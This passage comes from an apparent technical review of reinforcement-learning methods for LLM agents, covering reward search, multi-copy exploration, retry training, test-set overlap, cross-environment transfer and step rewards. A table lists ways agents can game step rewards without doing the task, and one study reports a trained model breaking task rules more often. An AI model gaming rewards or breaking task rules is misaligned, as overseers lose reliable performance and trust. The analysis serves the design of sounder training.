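| Search | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new instances | ALFWorld, new types | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new instances | ScienceWorld, new types |
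|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| A formula for each stage | 91.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 31.3 |

Changing the formula between stages doubled success on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld but added only about one point on new task types. In ALFWorld, the same change added less than a point on familiar tasks and 11.4 points on new types. Success on familiar tasks is therefore a poor predictor of success on new types, even when comparing two versions of one method.

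This makes the ALFWorld gain harder to explain, because the search scores formulas only on practised task types. It can favour the formula that transfers better only if that formula also does better on those types. It mostly learns to avoid formulas that fail outright. In the first round of one ALFWorld search, four formulas scored between 0 and 2.3%, and the other four between 85.0% and 89.5%. GRPO's advantages were about −1 for each failure and between +0.94 and +1.04 for the rest, so the update barely distinguished the best formula from the fourth best.

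The search may have helped mainly by giving success more weight. One formula that seems to weight all four numbers equally, like the simple average, scored 77.9% in this search, while most of the other working formulas scored between 82% and 90%. If the extra weight explains most of the gain, a developer could get much of the benefit by setting a large weight for success by hand.

Cheng and colleagues compared the trained proposer with ones that stay fixed during the search, but only on school maths problems. Accuracy was 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formulas, 76.5% with random search and 75.8% with the plain outcome reward. It is not known whether random search would do as well in ALFWorld.

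The ALFWorld search with one formula used 128 training runs of 40 epochs, equivalent to 51 full runs. The staged search used the equivalent of eight full runs and transferred better. A fairer baseline than a single GRPO run would be outcome-only training with the same total compute, especially because wider sampling might help outcome-only training on hard tasks.

### Exploring several copies at once

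Zhang, Huang and colleagues' method, DPEPO, changes how the agent explores by letting it control up to four copies of the same environment and act in several of them at each step. The agent might look for a candle on three shelves at once, then continue in whichever copy looks most promising. The attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the goal in any copy.

The agent first imitates examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, which worked from five hand-written ones. It then trains with a reward for success and a score for variety. If A is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt and r_t scores the variety of step t, the step's advantage is

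$$A_t=\begin{cases} r_t\,A & \text{if } A>0\\ (2-r_t)\,A & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score r_t is 2 for a step that repeats nothing, and lower if the agent has already taken the same action, or taken it after the same observation. If the agent acts in one copy and has already repeated both twice, the score is 1.64. In a success with an advantage A of +1.73, a fresh step gets +3.46 and the repeated one +2.84. In a failure with an A of −0.58, the fresh step gets 0 and the repeated one −0.21. If every attempt in a group fails, A is 0 and so is every step's advantage, so the agent can't learn anything from that group through these scores, as it could through RLVMR's step rewards.

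The results for ScienceWorld with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look impressive at first:

| Training | Familiar | New instances | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1% | 30.1% | 26.6% |
| GiGPO | 53.4% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| RLVMR | 67.2% | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| DPEPO, imitation only | 66.5% | 62.2% | 48.1% |
| DPEPO, full method | 66.6% | 66.5% | 51.0% |

DPEPO had nearly all of its lead on new task types before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning added 2.9 points, or 1.8 without the scores for variety. The smaller model reached 34.2% on new types with the full method. The DPEPO paper's ScienceWorld scores for the GRPO, GiGPO and RLVMR baselines match those of Cheng and colleagues almost exactly, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements of them.

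Four copies also give the agent more chances to succeed. If an agent succeeds on 26.6% of independent attempts and every task is equally hard, at least one of four attempts will succeed 71% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but GRPO with four attempts might still match DPEPO's 51.0%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave GiGPO repeated attempts in ALFWorld and DPEPO still did better, but they tested only types of chore the agents had practised.

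### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent could also make its attempts in sequence and learn from each failure. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) trains agents to do this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting point. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and a new plan, and its next prompt includes these notes and the earlier attempt.

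The training reward links the attempts. If g is the discounted return within one attempt, the return for step t of attempt n is

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

where N is the number of attempts and γ is usually 0.6. Suppose success earns 10 and there is no discount within an attempt. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, every step of the failed attempt gets a return of 6, where an ordinary outcome reward would give it nothing. A first attempt that finds the mug but runs out of time can therefore earn credit for helping the second. So can a first attempt that found nothing, if the second succeeds by luck, so LaMer also depends on averaging over many attempts.

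Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four types of ALFWorld task and held out cooling and two-object tasks. In the table, "ordinary training" means reinforcement learning with separate attempts.

| Task type | Untrained | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine under a lamp | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
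| Cool (held out) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Two objects (held out) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary training raised success on both held-out types by about 15 points, compared with an average of 24 on the practised types. This is direct evidence that rewarding success can improve performance on new kinds of chore. LaMer added another 22.9 points on cooling and 14.2 on two-object tasks. It also stayed ahead on harder versions of two puzzle games, leading by about ten points in Sokoban and five in Minesweeper at the hardest settings.

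Part of the advantage may come from how the agent uses its later attempts. The held-out figures probably count success within three attempts, as the paper's other summary results do. In WebShop, LaMer solved fewer tasks than GiGPO on the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) but more within three attempts (89.1% against 75.2%). LaMer is therefore most useful where an agent can find out that it failed and start again. A household robot may be able to do this after putting the wrong mug in the coffee machine, but a shopping agent may be unable to undo buying the wrong shoes.

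The comparison is otherwise fair, since both methods used up to 24 attempts per task in each update. LaMer took about twice as long, though, because its attempts had to run one after another. The notes seem to matter more than the record of past attempts. In Sokoban, the agent solved 56.4% of puzzles with only its notes and 34.8% with only the record.

### Practised goals in the WebShop test

Test results show little about how well an agent handles new tasks if it has already trained on the test tasks. *Credit Assignment* reports this kind of fault in WebShop as the verl-agent code runs it. The code uses 6,910 shopping goals, each a request for a product with particular options. In each environment, it shuffles the list with a different random seed, then reserves the first 500 goals for validation and uses the rest for training. The 500 goals in a validation environment therefore differ from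 the 500 that a training environment leaves out, and 91% of the validation goals are available for training.

The agent practises only some of these goals. A standard run draws 16 goals in each of 150 iterations, or 2,400 in total. If it draws them at random, it practises about 29% of the full list. That overlap is still large enough that the test goals can't be called new.

To correct the fault, the paper shuffled the goals once for every environment, reserved 500 for testing and removed 10 training goals that had the same wording as a test goal. It then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter agents, one with GRPO and one with GRPO plus a second model's scores for each step.

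| Training | Original split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with step scores | 72.2% | 77.0% |

Success was higher on the corrected split, whereas it would probably have been lower if memorised goals had inflated the original results. But the test goals also changed, and the paper warns against comparing the two splits. The corrected figures come from single runs, and GRPO's published WebShop results differ by almost ten points between papers. So it's unclear how much the overlap matters, or whether it explains why the advantage from step scores shrank from 13.1 points to 7.8.

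WebShop figures from this code can still help compare methods run under the same conditions, because every agent could practise the test goals. The comparison would be unfair only if one method memorised more than another. The figures don't measure how well an agent handles requests it has never practised. Even the corrected split shares products between training and testing, and it can't test new types of task, since the agent always buys one product that fits a request.

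### Rotating the held-out types

ALFWorld could provide a much better test if researchers rotated the task types they hold out. Each agent would train on four types and be tested on the other two. Three held-out pairs would cover all six types: heating with cooling, cleaning with two-object tasks, and pick-and-place with examining under a lamp. Heating and cooling would be held out together because they are very similar, so an agent that had practised one would have an advantage on the other.

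The experiment would mainly compare GRPO with only the final reward, GiGPO, and GRPO with step rewards. All the agents would start from the same model, either with the same demonstrations or with none, and get the same number of attempts at each test task. Comparing them with the untrained model and with agents trained on all six task types would show how much of each drop in performance comes from the task types being new and how much from their being harder.

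With three training runs for each method and pair, this takes 27 runs per model size, plus nine runs on all six types. *Credit Assignment* reports that a GRPO or GiGPO run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes under 30 hours on a recent GPU, so the small-model runs would need about 1,000 GPU hours, roughly half of what that paper used in total. Repeating the experiment with at least a 7-billion-parameter model matters because GiGPO's deficit on ScienceWorld's new types almost disappeared at that size. If step rewards teach an agent to reason better, their advantage should hold across all three pairs even when every agent has seen the same demonstrations.

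## Performance in environments the agent never trained in

An agent given a new kind of chore can still rely on familiar rooms and commands, but an unseen environment may have neither. Two 2026 studies trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Performance in the other environments rose slightly on average in one study and mostly fell in the other.

### Large gains in one environment, small gains in the rest

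In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and eight attempts per task. Each agent trained in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, TextCraft, BabyAI or SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine. They tested every agent in all five. Each column of the table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores after training in one environment, with the training environment in bold.

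| Tested in | Untrained | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | **86.50** | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | **46.12** | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | **80.88** | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | **92.00** | 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | **88.79** |

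The agents gained an average of 50.7 points with the smaller model and 41.5 with the larger one in the environments they trained in, but only 3.32 and 3.44 points in the other environments.

The larger model's average also depends heavily on BabyAI, where all four agents that trained elsewhere improved, by 10.6 points on average. Without the BabyAI tests, the larger model's average gain in unseen environments falls to 1.7 points, though the smaller model's barely changes. The larger model's average change was close to zero in SearchQA and slightly negative in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that these two are hard to transfer to because they accept only exact commands and give little feedback, such as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

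The biggest gain came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, where the larger model's score rose by 18.48 points. Both environments require the agent to search for information. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and then chose an item from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

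Agents generalized much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to new environments. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The smaller model, trained only on easy ALFWorld tasks, improved from 8.0 to 82.0 on hard ones. SearchQA was again an exception, as the larger model's score on hard tasks rose only from 10.4 to 21.1.

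Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten comparisons.

Training also shortened the rollouts. After the smaller model trained on easy BabyAI tasks, its average rollout fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19, and the text it wrote fell from 625 tokens to 161. In one example, the untrained agent wandered before it found a yellow ball, while the trained agent went straight to it.

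### The loss after BabyAI training

Training the larger model in BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list, reasoned less over long tasks and then struggled to write valid actions in WebShop.

Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The smaller model had the same list in BabyAI, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't supply lists either, but the larger model trained in BabyAI improved slightly in both. Dependence on a list may have contributed to the larger model's loss in WebShop, but something about that model or that pair of environments must matter too. Training another agent in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

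The loss doesn't look like a fluke, since it recurred after different first stages of training. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in TextCraft and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.00 during the BabyAI stage. The score also fell during that stage when the first environment was ALFWorld (from 34.31 to 25.68) or SearchQA (from 47.07 to 44.36).

### How agents fail in unfamiliar environments

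Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort failed rollouts into eight types of error. Confirmation bias, in which the agent becomes sure without checking that it has the answer or has finished a step, accounted for more than 10% of errors in every setting. In SearchQA, guessing or making up facts instead of searching accounted for 23.8% of errors by agents that had trained there and 21.2% by agents that hadn't.

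Other errors depended more on where the agent had trained. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot what they had done in 4.3% of their errors, compared with 21.9% for the other agents. These are percentages of errors, not of all attempts, so they don't show how often agents made these mistakes.

One failure resembles the circling that persists in ALFWorld. In SearchQA, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search, got the same results and failed. The agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but recovered by making its query more specific. Changing an approach after it fails should be useful in any environment, but in this case the ALFWorld agent didn't carry that habit over from its training.

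Xi and colleagues take the errors as a sign that agents become overconfident after training. But they compare trained agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments. To show that training caused the overconfidence, they would also need to measure the untrained model's errors.

### Adding a second environment

If an agent transfers poorly, developers can train it in more environments. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in every ordered pair of the five environments. After training in WebShop and then in TextCraft, the model scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 it reached by training in TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score hardly changed.

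That pair did better than average. Across all 20 pairs, the second stage lowered the score in the first environment by an average of 2.0 points. The score in the second environment averaged 2.3 points lower than if the agent had trained only there, and it was higher in just five pairs. Xi and colleagues describe sequential training as matching or exceeding single-environment training, which is too favourable. The worst case was ALFWorld followed by BabyAI, where the agent scored 75.59 in BabyAI, compared with 88.79 after training in BabyAI alone. These losses are still small compared with the gains from training in an environment at all.

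The order of training also affected scores in unseen environments. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA, instead of after it, raised the score by 15.63 points in TextCraft and 10 points in ALFWorld.

Longer training sequences that covered all five environments did about as well as training on a random mixture of their tasks, though they caused some forgetting, mainly in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Training in all five is useful for an agent that needs to work in all of them, but it leaves no unseen environment in which to test whether the mixture improved transfer.

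### Mostly losses with Llama

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, which would have made a fall there impossible to see. They therefore prepared two starting checkpoints, or saved versions of the model:

- The **WebShop checkpoint** had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success there to 34.4%.
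- The **fine-tuned checkpoint** also imitated expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, along with the WebShop checkpoint's own rollouts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

Agents were trained from each checkpoint for 150 steps of GRPO in one environment, with three training seeds. The table gives success rates, again with the training environment in bold. ScienceWorld is left out for agents trained from the WebShop checkpoint because success there stayed near zero.

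| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop checkpoint | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Then trained in ALFWorld | **73.0%** | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| Then trained in WebShop | 10.8% | **58.0%** | 12.8% | – |
| Then trained in Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | **48.5%** | – |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Then trained in ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
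| Then trained in WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Then trained in Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| Then trained in ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Success fell in 16 of the 18 tests outside the training environment. The average change was −9.5 points from the WebShop checkpoint and −4.4 from the fine-tuned one.

Many of these tests measure forgetting instead of transfer to an unseen environment. For example, one agent learned to shop in WebShop through reinforcement learning, and its success rate there fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after it moved on to household chores. It still did much better in WebShop than the original Llama model, which almost never succeeded.

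Only seven of the tests use an environment the agent had never trained in. Five of these show losses, and the average change across all seven is −4.3 points. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain all of the losses, though half of the total change comes from a single result, the fall from 25.8% to 10.8% in ALFWorld after more WebShop training.

The smaller changes could also be due to chance. All eight starting success rates match a whole number of successes in 128 attempts. If each test used 128 attempts, each rate would have a standard error of about three to four percentage points. Several results are compared with the same starting rate, so an unusually lucky starting test would make all of them look like losses.

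### Which environments do less damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that might explain how much an agent loses elsewhere. They settled on two:

- **State information richness** is how much text the agent has to process at each step. They measure it by the average number of characters in the environment's states.
- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. They measure it by the average length of the fine-tuned checkpoint's rollouts, counting every failure as 50 steps.

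They ranked the training environments by how well the resulting agents did elsewhere. A lower total means better ranks.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average steps | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training in a more realistic environment didn't seem to help. The agent trained on Sokoban scored 13.0% in ScienceWorld, while the agent trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0%, even though ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve carrying and using objects in rooms. Both agents scored below the 18.0% they had before training.

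Four environments are too few to establish what causes the ranking, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and both measures have problems. Sokoban's states are long partly because the prompt gives the coordinates of every wall. The same six-by-six grid would fit in 36 symbols. The measure of planning depends mostly on how often the agent fails. If p is its success rate and L is the average length of a successful rollout, then

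$$\text{average steps}=pL+50(1-p)$$

At the starting success rate of 14.1% in Sokoban, failures account for 43 of the 44 steps. A successful rollout takes only about seven steps, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban therefore ranks as harder to plan on this measure because the agent fails there more often, even though its solutions are shorter.

Another possibility is that the more an agent learns in its training environment, the more it loses elsewhere. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for 300 steps instead of 150. The agent that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint gained 68.4 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. It still did better than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop, at 36.9% against 30.5%, but no longer led in ScienceWorld. The type of environment may matter, but this test doesn't rule out the amount of training as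 a cause.

### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the two properties by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about objects unrelated to the task, such as a rusty pan or a cracked bowl. In WebShop, they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban, they described objects outside the walls. They did this in about half of the rollouts and left the tasks, commands and rewards unchanged.

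The extra text raised success outside the training environment by 2.8 points on average. The WebShop agent from the fine-tuned checkpoint improved most in ALFWorld, from 17.0% to 25.8%. In 14 of 15 tests, however, the agent still did worse than before reinforcement learning.

The size of the benefit is partly unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures. Liu and colleagues define the relative change as

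$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_e\big(G_{\text{added text}}(e)-G_{\text{ordinary}}(e)\big)}{\sum_e G_{\text{ordinary}}(e)}$$

where G(e) is the success rate in unseen environment e. For ALFWorld training from the WebShop checkpoint, their text gives an improvement of 7.0% and their table gives 32.6%. The success rates in the same table rise from 15.2% to 23.8% in WebShop and fall from 14.0% to 11.2% in Sokoban, which works out at 19.9%. The success rates are the safer guide.

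The experiment is still better evidence than the ranking, because it compares agents trained on the same tasks. It supports adding distracting text specifically, but it doesn't show that any environment with long observations will produce an agent that transfers well.

### Earlier fine-tuning and written reasoning

Earlier training also affected how much success the agents later lost. After Sokoban training, the agent from the WebShop checkpoint had lost 56% of its starting success in WebShop, while the one from the fine-tuned checkpoint had lost 11%. WebShop training reduced their success in ALFWorld by 58% and 22%, respectively.

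Liu and colleagues trained the agent to imitate its own rollouts from ALFWorld and WebShop, including the failed ones. Practice in producing that kind of text may have been enough to preserve the skill.

The fine-tuning didn't include Sokoban and didn't protect performance there. After ALFWorld training, Sokoban success rose from 12.5% to 14.0% with the WebShop checkpoint but fell from 14.1% to 9.8% with the fine-tuned one. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning protects performance in the environments it covers but increases forgetting in others. The evidence for increased forgetting is weaker, since it comes from changes of a few points in one environment.

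Their comparison of the checkpoints also gives different numbers for some of the main results. It lists the ALFWorld-trained agents' success in WebShop as 10.8% and 17.8%, rather than 15.2% and 30.5%. With the main figures, which are used here throughout, the agents lost 56% and 20% of their starting success, so the conclusion is the same.

Written reasoning made a larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained and tested further agents that wrote only commands. After ALFWorld training from the fine-tuned checkpoint, success in WebShop was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without it. From the WebShop checkpoint, it was 15.2% and 0.8%. Across all the reported tests in other environments, success was lower without reasoning in 13 of 17, by 6.1 points on average. Three of the four exceptions were in Sokoban. (The paper's summary gives relative drops of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success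 rate, so these comparisons use the rates themselves.)

Removing reasoning often did little harm in the training environment. The ALFWorld agent from the WebShop checkpoint improved from 73.0% to 77.0%, consistent with Zhang and Zhang's finding that GRPO agents did better in ALFWorld without reasoning. An agent may memorise which command usually follows a familiar observation, and then have no other way to choose commands in a new environment.

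The reasoning was not necessarily sound. In one Sokoban sample, the agent stands directly below the box and concludes that it should move right to push it, but that move would take the agent into a wall. The experiment also lacks a test of the starting checkpoints without reasoning, so some of the difference may have existed before training, because a model that has to answer at once may do worse in an unfamiliar environment.

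### Why the studies disagree

Both studies use ALFWorld and WebShop, so their results in those environments can be set side by side. Each cell gives performance before and after training.

| Study and starting model | Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.30 → 21.86 | 13.19 → 23.06 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.59 → 34.31 | 26.56 → 24.13 |
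| Liu and colleagues, WebShop checkpoint | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned checkpoint | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The starting checkpoints are a likelier cause of the disagreement than the difference in environments, which doesn't fully explain it. Xi and colleagues began with ordinary Qwen models, which may have failed some tasks only because they didn't write actions in the required format. Training in any environment could fix that and produce small gains everywhere. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints already had some agent training, so they had less to gain from learning the format and more to forget. Counting unreadable outputs before and after training would show how much of the transfer comes from learning the action format.

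How much of an earlier skill an agent loses may also depend on the base model or on how thoroughly it learned that skill. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell from 86.50 to 85.99. Llama, trained in the same order, lost more than half of its WebShop success. However, Llama had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps, while Qwen had trained until its performance levelled off, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the amount of training.

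Lists of actions don't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' prompts list the available actions in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, and give command templates and objects in ScienceWorld, so an agent that came to depend on such help would still have it in the next environment. If losing the list were the main problem, Llama should have transferred better than Qwen.

The rewards differ too. Liu and colleagues use the defaults in Feng and colleagues' code, including the penalty for invalid actions. Xi and colleagues use a pass-or-fail reward in SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld, but graded rewards in WebShop and BabyAI, where the score can rise even if the agent doesn't fully succeed more often. Among other differences, Xi and colleagues' agents see the whole rollout so far, while Liu and colleagues' see only the last observation or two.

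The two studies' results show that training on final success can leave an agent little better, or worse, in a new environment. Neither study compares agents trained in the same environment with different rewards, so the results can't show that the outcome reward is the cause. An agent trained in the same environment with step rewards or on demonstrations might have performed just as poorly in the new one.

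### Larger models and more environments

Reports on larger models suggest that narrow training still transfers unevenly, but that training across many environments improves results on new tool-use tests. None of these reports repeats the two studies' design, so the comparison is indirect.

The closest study is *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026). Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model separately on five sets of tasks, scoring only the final answer or final state, though some of the rewards gave partial credit. The version trained to answer questions about PDF documents improved from 13.5% to 21.5% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation with different tools.

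On tasks with a spreadsheet, the share of attempts in which the model neither read the spreadsheet nor searched the shared drive fell from 27.5% to 11.7% after training. In one task, the original model converted invoices using exchange rates from memory, while the trained version found the current rates in a file. The model had learned to look things up through training with an outcome reward, and it did so even with tools it had never used in training.

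But it also broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7%, which suggests that an agent can carry over its skill at finishing tasks without showing the restraint a new setting requires. The version trained on tool use, which received a reward of zero or less when it made forbidden changes, broke rules less often after training.

Other changes of setting removed most of the benefit. The version trained on software tasks gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Mehta and Chen connected it to its tools through a program it had used in training. With a different program, it gained only 1.6 points, which could be chance. AutomationBench was the only test in a domain far from a version's training, so the evaluation could have missed losses in other domains.

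Developers report different results on how much training on code improves performance on other tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a broad set of synthetic agent tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, while training restricted to code and search did not. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale training on code tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two results may not conflict if that training included the environments MiMo's developers had also built for web development and general tool use.

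The Meituan LongCat team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detailed results for broad training. The team trained a 560-billion-parameter model in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains, relying mainly on outcome rewards. They also tried training with ambiguous requests and with tools that failed or returned incomplete results. The table gives average scores over four attempts on two tool-use benchmarks and on noisy versions of both.

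| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

These gains are much larger than most of those in Xi and colleagues' unseen environments, so an outcome reward doesn't prevent useful transfer. But there were so many training domains that some probably resembled the tests. The model was also trained on synthetic examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. The noise helped mainly on the noisy tests, whereas Liu and colleagues' irrelevant text helped a little on ordinary tests.

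*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether variety itself helps by holding the amount of training data fixed. It compared 849 models trained on synthetic applications and tested on unfamiliar ones. As the number of training tasks grew, adding new tools and new database contents became more useful than adding tasks for the same tools. This makes variety a plausible cause of the gains from broad training. However, the models were trained to imitate a stronger one, because reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much, and training with an outcome reward could give different results.

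NVIDIA's developers already assume that variety in training matters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on all environments together, except in a separate software engineering stage, partly to keep the model from getting worse at individual tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they also varied the programs that connect the model to its tools, so that it would not overfit to any one program.

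## Whether step rewards correct these faults or add new ones

Training on final success alone stalls when every attempt fails, and it leaves agents repeatedly searching the same places. Rewarding individual steps can address both faults directly. But the agent may then focus on earning the step reward instead of completing the task, and some step rewards have made agents perform worse than they did without one.

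*Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, notes that step rewards take more work to obtain than a check of the final answer, because they need human labels or many extra attempts. It adds that DeepSeek-R1's developers listed reward models for steps among the methods that had not worked for them. Newer designs reduce this work by getting step scores from a program or from a general model not trained to score steps.

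### What a step reward can pay for

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) sorts step rewards by whether the scores come from checks on single tool calls, judgements by language models, or exact solvers that work only in controlled environments. The behaviour being rewarded is a better guide to how a reward can go wrong than the source of its score.

| The reward pays for | Fault it can correct | How to earn it without doing the task |
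|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Outputs the environment can't read | Write "look" at every step |
| Partial completion | Near misses that earn nothing | Do the easy parts and stop |
| New places or observations | Circling | Tour the house and never touch the mug |
| Correct predictions | Not knowing what an action will do | Stay where nothing changes |
| Progress that a program can check | Credit for detours in a success | Undo a good step and redo it |
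| Another model's approval | The same, where no exact check exists | Take the kinds of step that the model scores highly |

The danger varies among step rewards. The usual penalty for invalid actions stops having any effect once the agent writes only valid commands. Partial credit lowered the AppWorld score of Pu and colleagues' agent by less than two points. RLVMR's tags combine two of these designs, since its rules check for progress but also reward searching new places.

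### The one addition that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of added reward never changes which policy is best. It is called **potential-based shaping**. A developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Each step then earns the change in potential:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

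Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 2 when the agent holds the dirty mug, 4 when it holds the clean mug, and 0 again once the rollout ends. With no discount (γ = 1), picking up the mug adds 2 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two actions. If it instead received a plain bonus of 2 for each pick-up, it could collect over 40 points before the step limit, compared with 10 for finishing the task.

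The guarantee holds because the changes cancel when they are added up over a rollout of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every rollout from the same starting state gets the same total, so shaping can't make one policy look better than another.

If GRPO compares the total rewards of whole rollouts, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. GiGPO's comparison of returns from the same state also cancels the shaping, if the shaping and the returns use the same discount. So when every rollout in a group fails, true potential-based shaping gives these methods nothing to learn from. It can help a method that credits each step with its own gain and ignores the later deductions, but such a method loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

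None of the practical designs discussed below fully meets the theorem's conditions. Some reward a change in potential but omit the deduction when a rollout fails. Others reward the quality of each step, which isn't a change in potential.

### Asking a model about each step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, from December 2026, gets its step scores from Jev 1.13, a closed, general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each rollout, Jev receives the task and a log of every action and observation, including whether the task succeeded. It is then asked, for each step, whether that step made progress towards completing the task.

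If p is the answer for a step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers over all steps in the group, the step's credit is

$$c=\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

The method, DM-PRM, multiplies this credit by a weight (1 in ALFWorld) and adds the result to the advantage from GRPO or another algorithm.

Suppose all eight attempts at the mug task fail, and the answers average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Picking up the mug, with an answer of 0.9, gets +3.75. A command that returns "Nothing happens", with an answer of 0.06, gets −0.45. The outcome reward would have given both steps zero.

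The model's answers were sensible even before training. In nine ALFWorld groups where every attempt failed, steps that reached a new place or opened or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

The table gives the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without and with the added credit. The GraphGPO method compares steps on a graph of the states that rollouts visit.

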